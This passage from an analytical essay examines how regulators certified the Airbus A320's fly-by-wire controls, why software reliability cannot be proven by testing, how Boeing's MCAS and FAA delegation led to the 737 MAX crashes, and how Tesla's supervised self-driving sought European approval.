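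The FAA adapted at least one of its special conditions from a French one dated April 1986, so European regulators were working on the rules before the first flight. This suggests that the rules were not all written after Airbus had finished the design, when changes would have been expensive. Holt (1987), in *The Certification Challenge of the High Technology Aircraft of the 1990's*, counted about 25 special conditions and expected them to become the baseline for later fly-by-wire aircraft.

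The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1988) replaced the old rule on losing electrical power, which referred to a period of at least five minutes, with a much stricter one. Airbus had to assume that the failure happened at night, in cloud and at the worst point in the flight, and show that the crew could still restart the engines, fly for 30 minutes in cloud and continue in clear air for the aircraft's maximum endurance. If the A320's normal supply fails, a small turbine drops into the airstream to power an emergency generator, and batteries cover the seven seconds or so before it starts.

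The conditions on structural loads were more mixed, tightening some requirements and relaxing another. The old rules considered how far the pilot might move the controls, but on the A320 the movement of a control surface also depends on the computers. Airbus therefore had to assume the largest movement the computers could command. It could use a lower design dive speed if the computers would automatically begin to recover from a dive. In return, the FAA required proof that, even after a failure, the aircraft would generally be free of flutter, a destructive vibration, up to at least 15% above its design cruising speed.

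The stall rules changed most. Airliners had to warn pilots of an approaching stall, but the FAA did not require the A320 to do so when its angle-of-attack limiter was working. If the limiter failed, the aircraft still had to give enough warning. Airbus also switched the limiter off during flight tests to show that the aircraft met the existing rules.

One stall condition hardly changed the minimum speed for the initial climb, though it looks like a concession to Airbus. The FAA reduced that minimum from 1.2 to 1.13 times the stall speed, but it had also redefined the stall speed as the slowest speed at which the wing could support the aircraft's full weight. The old definition used the lowest speed the aircraft reached during the stall maneuver, which was about 6% lower. If the new stall speed is 100 knots, the old one is about 94, so the minimum climb speed would be 112.8 knots (1.2 × 94)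 under the old rule and 113 knots (1.13 × 100) under the new one.

### Objections and answers

One commenter wanted an independent mechanical backup for the flight controls. The FAA replied that fly-by-wire already worked on military aircraft, the space shuttle and secondary controls such as airliners' flaps and brakes. It added that the A320 had mechanical rudder and trim controls. The comparisons with flaps and military aircraft were weak, because an aircraft can land without flaps and many military pilots can eject.

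Like Sutter, three commenters worried that because the two sidesticks were not connected, neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The FAA accepted that research had found some form of coupling "highly desirable" but said its absence was not unsafe in itself. It required only that either pilot be able to correct or override the other without creating a hazard. Another commenter wanted pilots to be able to override the computers' limits. The FAA refused, saying the limits were wide enough for safe maneuvering.

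Other commenters wanted easier conditions. Several argued that Airbus should test critical electronics against radio interference of 100 volts per meter, but the FAA kept its figure of 200. Two asked the FAA to drop a requirement to monitor the reliability of the system that reduced loads on the structure. The FAA refused because the structure's strength depended on that reliability. It did relax a requirement on strength after structural damage when a commenter pointed out that its proposal was stricter than existing guidance.

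The comments therefore moved the conditions in both directions, and the FAA gave technical reasons for its answers.

### Why testing could not settle the question

For physical faults, a catastrophic failure of the flight controls had to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Three billion faultless hours could demonstrate this rate, but one aircraft would need more than 340,000 years to fly them. The target is not excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it would still give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has several critical systems.

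Testing many copies of a system at once does not shorten the test enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli considered a system that should fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. With 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli took data from six programs and extrapolated from the rate at which engineers found and corrected faults. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. Testers find the common faults first, and the rest may be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years.

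Using different programs in different computers reduces the risk, but nobody can assume that the programs fail independently, the way the redundancy calculation for automatic landing assumed its channels did. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A mistake in the specification can affect every version, and some inputs are harder to handle correctly.

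Butler and Finelli show how easily a test could miss this. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, the system is 100 times worse than the target, but a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of finding no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident someone with no prior opinion about the software should be after a test without failures. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of running without failure for the next 1,000 hours, and a 10% chance for the next 9,000. Anyone who wants to be much more confident than that needs strong reasons from outside the test.

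A good development method is one such reason, but Littlewood and Strigini think it supports only a modest claim. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and one again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

### What regulators accepted instead

Regulators avoided the problem by applying the numerical target only to physical failures, such as a broken wire or a dead processor, whose rates engineers can measure. For software, they relied on DO-178A, a standard for how companies developed and tested their programs. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) describes certification under this standard as an examination of the development process more than of the system itself. Johnson and Butler saw many indications that the A320 was premature.

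Mike DeWalt, an FAA software specialist, told Beatson that the agency could not read all the code. Its reviewers instead chose a function, such as control of the left aileron, and followed it through design and testing. Brian Perry, head of avionics and electrical systems at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitted that the authorities could not fully verify that the software had no errors, which he called "not satisfactory" but "a fact of life."

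Leveson accepted that manufacturers meant well, but argued that without outside review, safety depended on their employees' competence, which she trusted less than their intentions. The FAA's expertise was also questionable. The Seattle Times' *Is The Faa Up To The Job?* (1995) reported that only 1% of the FAA engineers who approved aircraft software had taken a software course in one recent two-year period. That figure comes from several years after the A320's approval, so it is weak evidence about the people who worked on that approval.

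The FAA used a measurable comparison where one was available. Engines with older mechanical controls lost thrust control about once in 100,000 hours, and the A320's electronic engine controls had to do at least as well. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without such a failure would show this with about 95% confidence, and the FAA allowed experience with similar units to count. No such comparison existed for the flight control software, because no airliner had depended on anything like it.

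Regulators were therefore able to judge in detail how the A320 behaved when power, sensors or computers failed, but not how often its software would go wrong. They relied instead on a careful process, a design that could tolerate some errors, and their engineers' opinion of both. Aviation has not found a better answer since. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the aviation software standard gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability, on the grounds that their results do not deserve confidence.

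### Habsheim and the other early crashes

On 26 June 1988, a few months after the A320 entered service, Air France flew one at an air show at Habsheim in eastern France. It passed over the runway at about 30 feet with its engines at low power, slowing down as its nose rose. The crew applied power, but the aircraft hit trees beyond the runway and caught fire, killing three passengers. The official investigation found that the aircraft had worked normally, that its engines had taken a normal time to speed up, and that the crew had flown too low and too slowly.

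The captain, Michel Asseline, said that the aircraft had shown him the wrong altitude and that its computers had limited his commands and prevented a climb. His complaint about the altitude had some basis. Two weeks after the crash, Air France sent Airbus a memo about a software fault in the altimeter, and British Airways had noticed the problem too. A false reading could explain why he flew lower than he intended, but not why the aircraft was so slow with so little power.

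His second complaint is harder to dismiss. The computers may well have restricted his command, as he said, but that would not show a malfunction. They were designed to limit how far a pilot could raise the nose near a stall, and regulators had approved that design. Without the limit, pulling back harder might have stalled the aircraft above the trees.

Three more fatal accidents followed. In February 1990 an A320 approached Bangalore too low and too slow and crashed short of the runway, killing 92 people. In 1992 another hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87, probably because the pilots thought the autopilot was in a different mode. Two people died in 1993 when an A320 landing at Warsaw failed to stop in time, after a problem with an electronic contact in the braking system.

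Pilots' mistakes are difficult to separate from automation in these cases. At Strasbourg, for example, the crew's mistake concerned the automation. The FAA had foreseen this kind of confusion, since one of its conditions required the A320 to show the crew which mode was active whenever changing modes significantly affected how the aircraft flew. But an indicator can meet that condition and still fail to attract a pilot's attention.

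A handling problem also appeared in service, although the FAA had required flight tests to show that the sidesticks were suitable for precise flying and for turbulence. In April 1995, an A320 began to oscillate while landing in Washington, as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's quick responses reinforced each other. Airbus changed the software to make the controls less sensitive. This fits Downer's argument that the faults of a new design tend to appear in service.

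By 1993 the A320 had flown about 1.5 million hours, with three fatal accidents before that year, or roughly one every 500,000 hours. The Boeing 757, which lacks fly-by-wire controls, had no fatal accident until late 1995, after more than a decade in service, according to the University of Bielefeld. This comparison favors the older technology, but it rests on few accidents, and the A320's pilots were still learning to fly it. In *A320 and B757 on the Liner*, Last (1989) compared the two as an airline pilot and found many of the pilot associations' early worries about the A320 groundless.

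The later record is much better. Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours by 2006. At the early rate, they would have had about 80 fatal accidents, but they had far fewer. Even if the flight controls never failed catastrophically in those hours, regulators could conclude only that the rate of such failures was below about one in 13 million hours, which is 75 times the target.

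### Whether sales pressure changed the decision

The published record contains no evidence that sales pressure weakened any special condition, but it does show one effect on timing. New special conditions normally take effect 30 days after publication, but the FAA made these effective immediately because it planned to certify the A320 on about 15 December 1988. Waiving the 30 days did not reduce the evidence for certification, since Airbus had known the proposed conditions for 14 months. Northwest was not due to receive its first A320 until June 1989, so a 30-day wait might not have delayed any passengers.

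The Habsheim crash led the FAA to add a requirement late in its approval of the A320. An organization that had observed the investigation asked for the flight recorder to store more data, because the aircraft's control surfaces no longer simply followed the pilot's movements. The FAA said it was very reluctant to accept major changes so late, since they could cause a manufacturer undue hardship, but it accepted most of the requests with Airbus's agreement. The change was easier because another authority already required a recorder that met many of them.

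Equipment that could not cause a crash shows clearer signs of haste. According to a Usenet summary on yarchive, the software that ran the cabin lights, signs and speakers was not ready when the first airlines received their aircraft, and British Airways had to bypass most of it. At first, airlines could take off only if all seven flight-control computers were working. Airbus asked to relax this rule only after the aircraft had been in service, arguing that experience justified flying with one computer out of order.

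The FAA's approval is more informative than the European one because the United States had not lent Airbus money and two American manufacturers competed with the A320. But the FAA was not entirely disinterested. Northwest wanted the aircraft, and American exporters needed the easier approval that the United States and France gave each other's aircraft under a 1973 agreement.

The published record also omits some of the decisions where pressure would be hardest to see. The FAA put the detailed standard for how the A320 should handle after a failure in a separate issue paper, explaining that a detailed special condition would leave too little latitude in applying it. A researcher would need that paper, and the test results FAA engineers accepted, to find out whether Airbus's schedule affected how the agency used that latitude.

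## Who checked the Boeing 737 MAX when the schedule was tight

Airbus presented the A320 as a new kind of aircraft, and the FAA wrote special conditions for it, but Boeing wanted regulators and airlines to see the 737 MAX as a familiar one. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX, the twelfth derivative, in March 2017. Two MAXs crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new software to push the nose down. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manual.

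### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings, which tended to make the nose pitch up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). When a sensor on the fuselage showed a high angle of attack, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

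The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

A computer that compared both sensors could have switched MCAS off when they disagreed. Without that comparison, safety depended on the pilots. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. To limit the resulting crashes to one per billion flight hours, crews would have to recover from all but one in 10,000 false activations.

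Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One slow response is weak evidence about the average pilot, but it was a strong warning about the design, which could tolerate very few slow responses.

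### The order that changed Boeing's plans

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees the next month that he didn't think Boeing would put new engines on the 737. He expected a completely new small aircraft toward the end of the decade.

That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260, half of them A320neos, and pledged to buy 100 of the re-engined 737s that Boeing was now offering. By the end of August Boeing had commitments for 496 of them. One industry analyst estimated that developing a new aircraft would have cost about $10 billion, and putting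 new engines on the old one about $3 billion.

The airlines' demand therefore affected the certification basis before the FAA had anything to examine. A new design has to meet the latest rules, but a derivative can keep older ones for parts that the changes don't affect, or where meeting the latest rule would be impractical or add little safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure. But it dealt with changes one at a time and did not require anyone to analyze how they all interacted across the whole aircraft.

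Boeing also used the procedure to avoid installing a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide which warning to deal with first. Such systems have been common on newly certified aircraft since 1982. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive.

### A million dollars per aircraft

Boeing promised airlines that their 737 pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, it agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 MAXs on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

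Moody's, the credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. The discount would have taken roughly 7% to 8% of its profit on each Southwest aircraft. Boeing could have absorbed that, but it had made the same promise to other airlines in its marketing. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course.

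The program's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the House committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed display that pilots could check against the measured speed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had. According to the meeting minutes, calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed with the plan.

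These minutes are unusually good evidence that commercial pressure affected a safety review, because the people involved wrote down their reason. But that reason was the cost of certification and training, and the minutes contain no reference to a delivery date.

### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, an extreme maneuver that airline pilots would hardly ever fly. It later found that the MAX also needed help to meet FAA requirements for behavior near a low-speed stall. On 30 March 2016, Teal and the program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. The software could now activate in conditions much closer to ordinary flight.

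Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. Leaving MCAS out was at least defensible when it operated only in an extreme maneuver, since pilots do not need to know about every function of a flight computer. The redesign undermined that reasoning, but nobody put MCAS back in the manual.

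Boeing did not properly revisit the hazard rating for MCAS. Manufacturers rate each possible failure by the harm it could do, and failures with more serious ratings must be rarer and get closer scrutiny. Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, and after the redesign it did not reevaluate the system or repeat its analyses of single and multiple failures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review confirmed that the safety documents had not kept up with the changes to MCAS.

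Some Boeing engineers raised concerns about MCAS during development. In December 2015 a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 MCAS worked against a pilot's corrections during a test flight, and an authorized employee raised concerns about faulty readings. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot might "fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position, which is almost exactly what happened to the pilots in both crashes.

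### Who knew

Teal approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom reported to him. At least four of the employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing recorded the slow response in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It had no record of giving these to the FAA and said it was not required to.

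The FAA had some of the relevant information. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported the Transportation Department inspector general's finding that FAA pilots test-flying the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew MCAS had been changed to work at lower speeds. The inspector general also found that Boeing had mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff, while playing down its importance.

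The FAA board that judged how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of MCAS, because Boeing had taken it out of the draft manual. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training that it thought pilots could finish in about two hours. Boeing had been prepared for as many as 16 hours. The FAA's pilots and its training specialists each had part of the information, and it seems nobody combined it.

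### Why manufacturers check their own aircraft

Congress first authorized the government to delegate aircraft checks to private engineers in the 1920s. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes the engineers who do this work as manufacturers' employees, usually with 15 to 20 years of experience, who hold key technical positions on the aircraft they assess. The manufacturer pays them, so the FAA can use far more than it could afford to hire.

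Downer thinks that delegation would be necessary even if the FAA had unlimited money. Engineers learn how a system is likely to fail by working closely on it, and an outsider cannot get the same knowledge from documents. The FAA therefore judges whether the engineers are competent and trustworthy, and relies on them to judge the aircraft. In the 1980s, FAA staff did not know enough about the 747-400's flight management system to contribute usefully to the test requirements or verify compliance. The FAA branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75% to 95% of test plans. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of engineers doing delegated work for each member of the FAA's certification staff rose from about 3 to 11.

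The safety record was good enough to make delegation seem reasonable. Downer cites 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 with an identified cause. Failures of the aircraft's design or systems caused only 15 of them (12.5%). In 1998 a National Research Council panel recommended an even closer partnership between the FAA and industry, although only four of its 12 members came from outside the industry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and concluded that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays involved.

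By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA's Boeing office had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that limited involvement and "inadequate awareness" of MCAS had left the FAA unable to assess independently whether Boeing's work on the system was good enough.

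Judging the people who check an aircraft, instead of the aircraft itself, works only if those people can report what they find. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The inspector general found cases in which Boeing managers had pushed for a finding of compliance without allowing enough time for a review. This is good evidence that deadlines affected the checking at Boeing, although neither the survey nor the inspector general's audit links this pressure to the decisions about MCAS.

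A larger FAA staff might also have missed the problem. After the first crash, FAA engineers re-examined Boeing's safety assessment and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood how MCAS worked from reading it. To find the flaw, reviewers would have had to question Boeing's engineers or fly the failure in a simulator themselves.

### Between the two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off in a MAX with a newly installed angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next morning, a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed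 into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a stabilizer that moves without their command. The agency had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the order but deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to its airline customers on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that without a correction to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. On the rough assumption that 4,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 40 years, the fleet would fly 480 million hours, with one crash every 32 million hours. That rate is about 30 times the limit of one per billion flight hours that applies to each potentially catastrophic failure.

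The FAA still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software. On the same assumptions, there would be one crash for every 10,700 years of flying by a single aircraft. If 300 MAXs were in service during the four and a half months before the second crash, they flew about 110 aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%. An official who trusted the estimate could reasonably have thought grounding the fleet was excessive.

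The FAA's estimate fitted the MAX's record badly. Airlines had about 250 MAXs by the time of the Lion Air crash. If the fleet had grown steadily over its 17 months in service, it had flown only about 180 aircraft-years. A single crash leaves the true rate very uncertain, but at 95% confidence it implies at least one crash in about 7,000 aircraft-years. The FAA estimated an even lower rate. It may have expected its November order to help, but an estimate of what would happen without a correction should not have depended on that order.

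During this period the FAA repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. HSToday reports that the inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the crashes broadly followed its usual process for assessing risk. If so, the FAA's decision to let the plane keep flying suggests a weakness in that process more than a favor to Boeing.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

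### The 2020 law and the 2022 waiver

Boeing changed MCAS so that it uses both sensors and does not activate repeatedly. In January 2020 it also recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, although avoiding that training had been one of the program's main aims. The FAA let the aircraft return to service that November.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two more versions, the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, were still awaiting approval, and Boeing had designed both with the older alerts.

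Neither version was ready by the deadline, and Congress waived it for both. In return, Congress required the MAX fleet to get an additional source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Supporters of the waiver argued that pilots who switch between versions are safer if the cockpits match. This argument has some merit, although Boeing had also used similarity between cockpits to argue against simulator training.

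The waiver clearly relaxed a requirement in response to demand, and elected legislators, not the regulator, granted it. Its effect on safety is harder to judge. The original rule would have improved only the new versions, while the waiver's conditions also cover MAXs already in service. But airlines will fly the new versions with the older alerting system for decades.

At the start of 2026, three years after the waiver removed the deadline, the FAA had still not certified either version. But it had begun to return some authority to Boeing. After the crashes, FAA inspectors took over the final approval of each new MAX before delivery. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing's employees resume this work in alternate weeks.

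The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open. One is for the FAA to update the rule that lets new versions of existing aircraft meet older requirements. That rule allowed the MAX to do without modern alerts. The FAA's independence came into question again while it was deciding whether to return the MAX to service. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

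### Whether the schedule was to blame

Boeing's reliance on a single sensor looks more like a bad engineering judgment than a result of the tight schedule. The judgment rested on the belief that pilots would respond quickly. Managers did keep a countdown clock in a conference room, and Leverkuhn told the House committee that one of their mantras was "the value of a day". But Boeing took more than five years to get from its first application to certification, and comparing two sensors would not have required a long delay.

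The two official reviews emphasized communication more than haste. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that gaps in it had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, asked whether poor communication had contributed to the failure to notice what could go wrong as MCAS became more aggressive.

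The House report is harsher and blames regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

Those minutes make it difficult to treat poor communication as a separate cause. Boeing's employees chose to present MCAS as part of an older system because they wanted to avoid more certification work and training. They would have had the same reason even with another year to finish the aircraft. Without the promise of no simulator training, they would have had much less reason to hide MCAS, and airline pilots might have first encountered it in a simulator rather than in flight.

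The MAX also complicates Downer's argument that modest changes to a proven aircraft are fairly safe. He attributes the MAX crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings", unlike the obscure failures that no test could have found. But Boeing could present MCAS as a small addition because the 737 was familiar. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not include MCAS among them.

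## Whether a supervising driver can stand in for proof of safety

Boeing relied on pilots to recognize and correct a faulty MCAS within seconds, and few people outside the company knew how much depended on them. Driver assistance relies on a human openly, since the driver is supposed to watch the car and correct its mistakes. The manufacturer therefore does not have to prove that the car can drive safely by itself. This makes approval much easier to get, but it also makes safety depend on how well ordinary people supervise a machine that nearly always works correctly.

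### How the label eases approval

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over, so the car has to detect hazards itself. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence that the company gave European regulators, quotes the SAE standard's explanation that a level expresses "the design intention for the feature". Two cars with identical software could therefore belong to different levels if only one manufacturer told the driver to keep watching.

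Many of Europe's technical rules for vehicles come from regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations. Carmakers' associations take part in the drafting groups but do not vote. For years Regulation 79, on steering, allowed continuous automatic steering only up to 10 km/h. Later amendments let cars keep to their lane at higher speeds if the driver held the wheel. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 lane keeping. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Regulation 171, from 2024, covers driver control assistance systems. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, these systems continuously help to control the car without taking over the whole driving task, and the driver must monitor them and intervene when necessary.

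A manufacturer can get permission to use its software in many more places if it claims only that the software can drive under supervision. The first Level 3 systems could work only in slow motorway traffic, because nobody would be watching the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise, and it drives through city junctions, roundabouts and streets full of cyclists.

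Even Regulation 171 was too restrictive for FSD, so Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start maneuvers such as lane changes by itself, without telling the driver to hold the wheel, on motorways and on other roads. A third would allow harder cornering, and a fourth would let the car exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic. The fifth would let it start a maneuver even if the monitoring system had just warned the driver for not paying attention, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the driver makes the system safe.

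Tesla reported no safety-critical events in its own tests in six European cities, but that result owes a good deal to the drivers. From June to November 2025, its trained drivers repeatedly followed set routes, and Tesla recorded a failure whenever they had to step in for safety or to prevent a traffic offense. They stepped in at 846 of 34,024 traffic lights, or about one in 40, and at 191 of 2,707 stop signs, or one in 14. Tesla lists 611 runs, lasting a little over an hour on average, so the drivers intervened at traffic lights more than once per run on average. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty, and cautious test drivers may at times have stepped in when the car would have coped.

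Improving the software does not necessarily make the combination of software and driver safer. Suppose the software mishandles one traffic light in 40 and the driver misses one in 1,000 of its mistakes. A mistake then goes uncorrected at one light in 40,000. If an update reduces the software's mistakes to one light in 400, but the driver comes to trust it and misses one mistake in 50, a mistake goes uncorrected at one light in 20,000, which is twice as often.

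### How well people supervise

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

Studies in cars have found that a similar problem develops over weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to observe 20 volunteers for a month. Half of them drove a Volvo that could keep itself in the center of its lane. By the end of the month, those using this feature were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers is a small group, but the study followed the same people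 as they got used to the system, which a short test can't do.

In 2024 IIHS reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's simpler system, for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, roughly one every three miles. About half of the reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so the count overstates how inattentive the drivers were. They responded quickly to reminders, but they learned how the warnings worked and fitted other activities around them.

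Newer systems watch the driver's eyes with a camera, which should be harder to fool. Tesla used this equipment to compare 16,013 lane changes under FSD with 12,294 manual ones, all in its European test cars. It counted how often the driver looked at a mirror, side window or screen in the five seconds before the car crossed the line. When moving right, drivers did so 91.8% of the time with FSD and 81.4% without it. When moving left, the figures were 92.4% and 90.7%.

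Tesla calls this strong evidence against complacency. It is good evidence that supervising does not immediately stop people from looking, but the drivers were Tesla's own test operators, whose job was to watch the car. Tesla also submitted results from demonstration drives by people who were not trained safety drivers, and found them consistent with the operators' results. Neither group resembles an owner who has commuted with FSD for six months without seeing it make a serious mistake.

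The American data come from ordinary owners. Over two months in late 2025, FSD made 513 million lane changes in North America. In 2.5% of them, the monitoring system had warned the driver in the preceding seven seconds. Tesla describes this as rare, but it amounts to about 13 million lane changes. The percentage also depends on how readily the system issues warnings, so a less sensitive system would make drivers look more attentive. Tesla's results on fatigue are more encouraging. Its cameras detected signs of fatigue a third as often per mile with FSD on American highways as in manual driving.

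On 31 March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) linked drivers' overreliance on assistance systems to two fatal crashes. According to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), the NTSB concluded that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) also cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It is hard to show that continuous assistance adds anything to the automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention that modern cars already have.

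### Corrections after sale

The United States has dealt with inattentive drivers mainly through recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added more alerts. In April 2024, more than eight years after Autopilot reached American roads, the agency opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued.

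NHTSA is now investigating whether FSD ignores red lights and whether it fails to warn drivers when glare or something else degrades its cameras. The second possibility is particularly worrying, because drivers can't compensate for degraded cameras if the car doesn't warn them.

China tightened its rules after a crash in March 2025 killed three students. Their car, a Xiaomi SU7 that had been in its assisted mode, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway. Xiaomi's data showed the car had been traveling at 116 km/h and had warned the driver of an obstacle only a few seconds before impact. At that speed a car covers about 97 meters in three seconds. Within weeks, the industry ministry told manufacturers to stop advertising driver-assistance systems as autonomous driving and to stop testing unfinished software on their customers.

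Both countries acted after people had died, whereas European authorities had to judge FSD before owners could use it.

### Eighteen months at RDW

Tesla approached the Dutch authority, RDW, in late 2024. Its European sales had fallen steeply, and it considered Full Self-Driving (FSD) important for reviving them. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes a November 2024 letter in which Tesla told RDW that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads".

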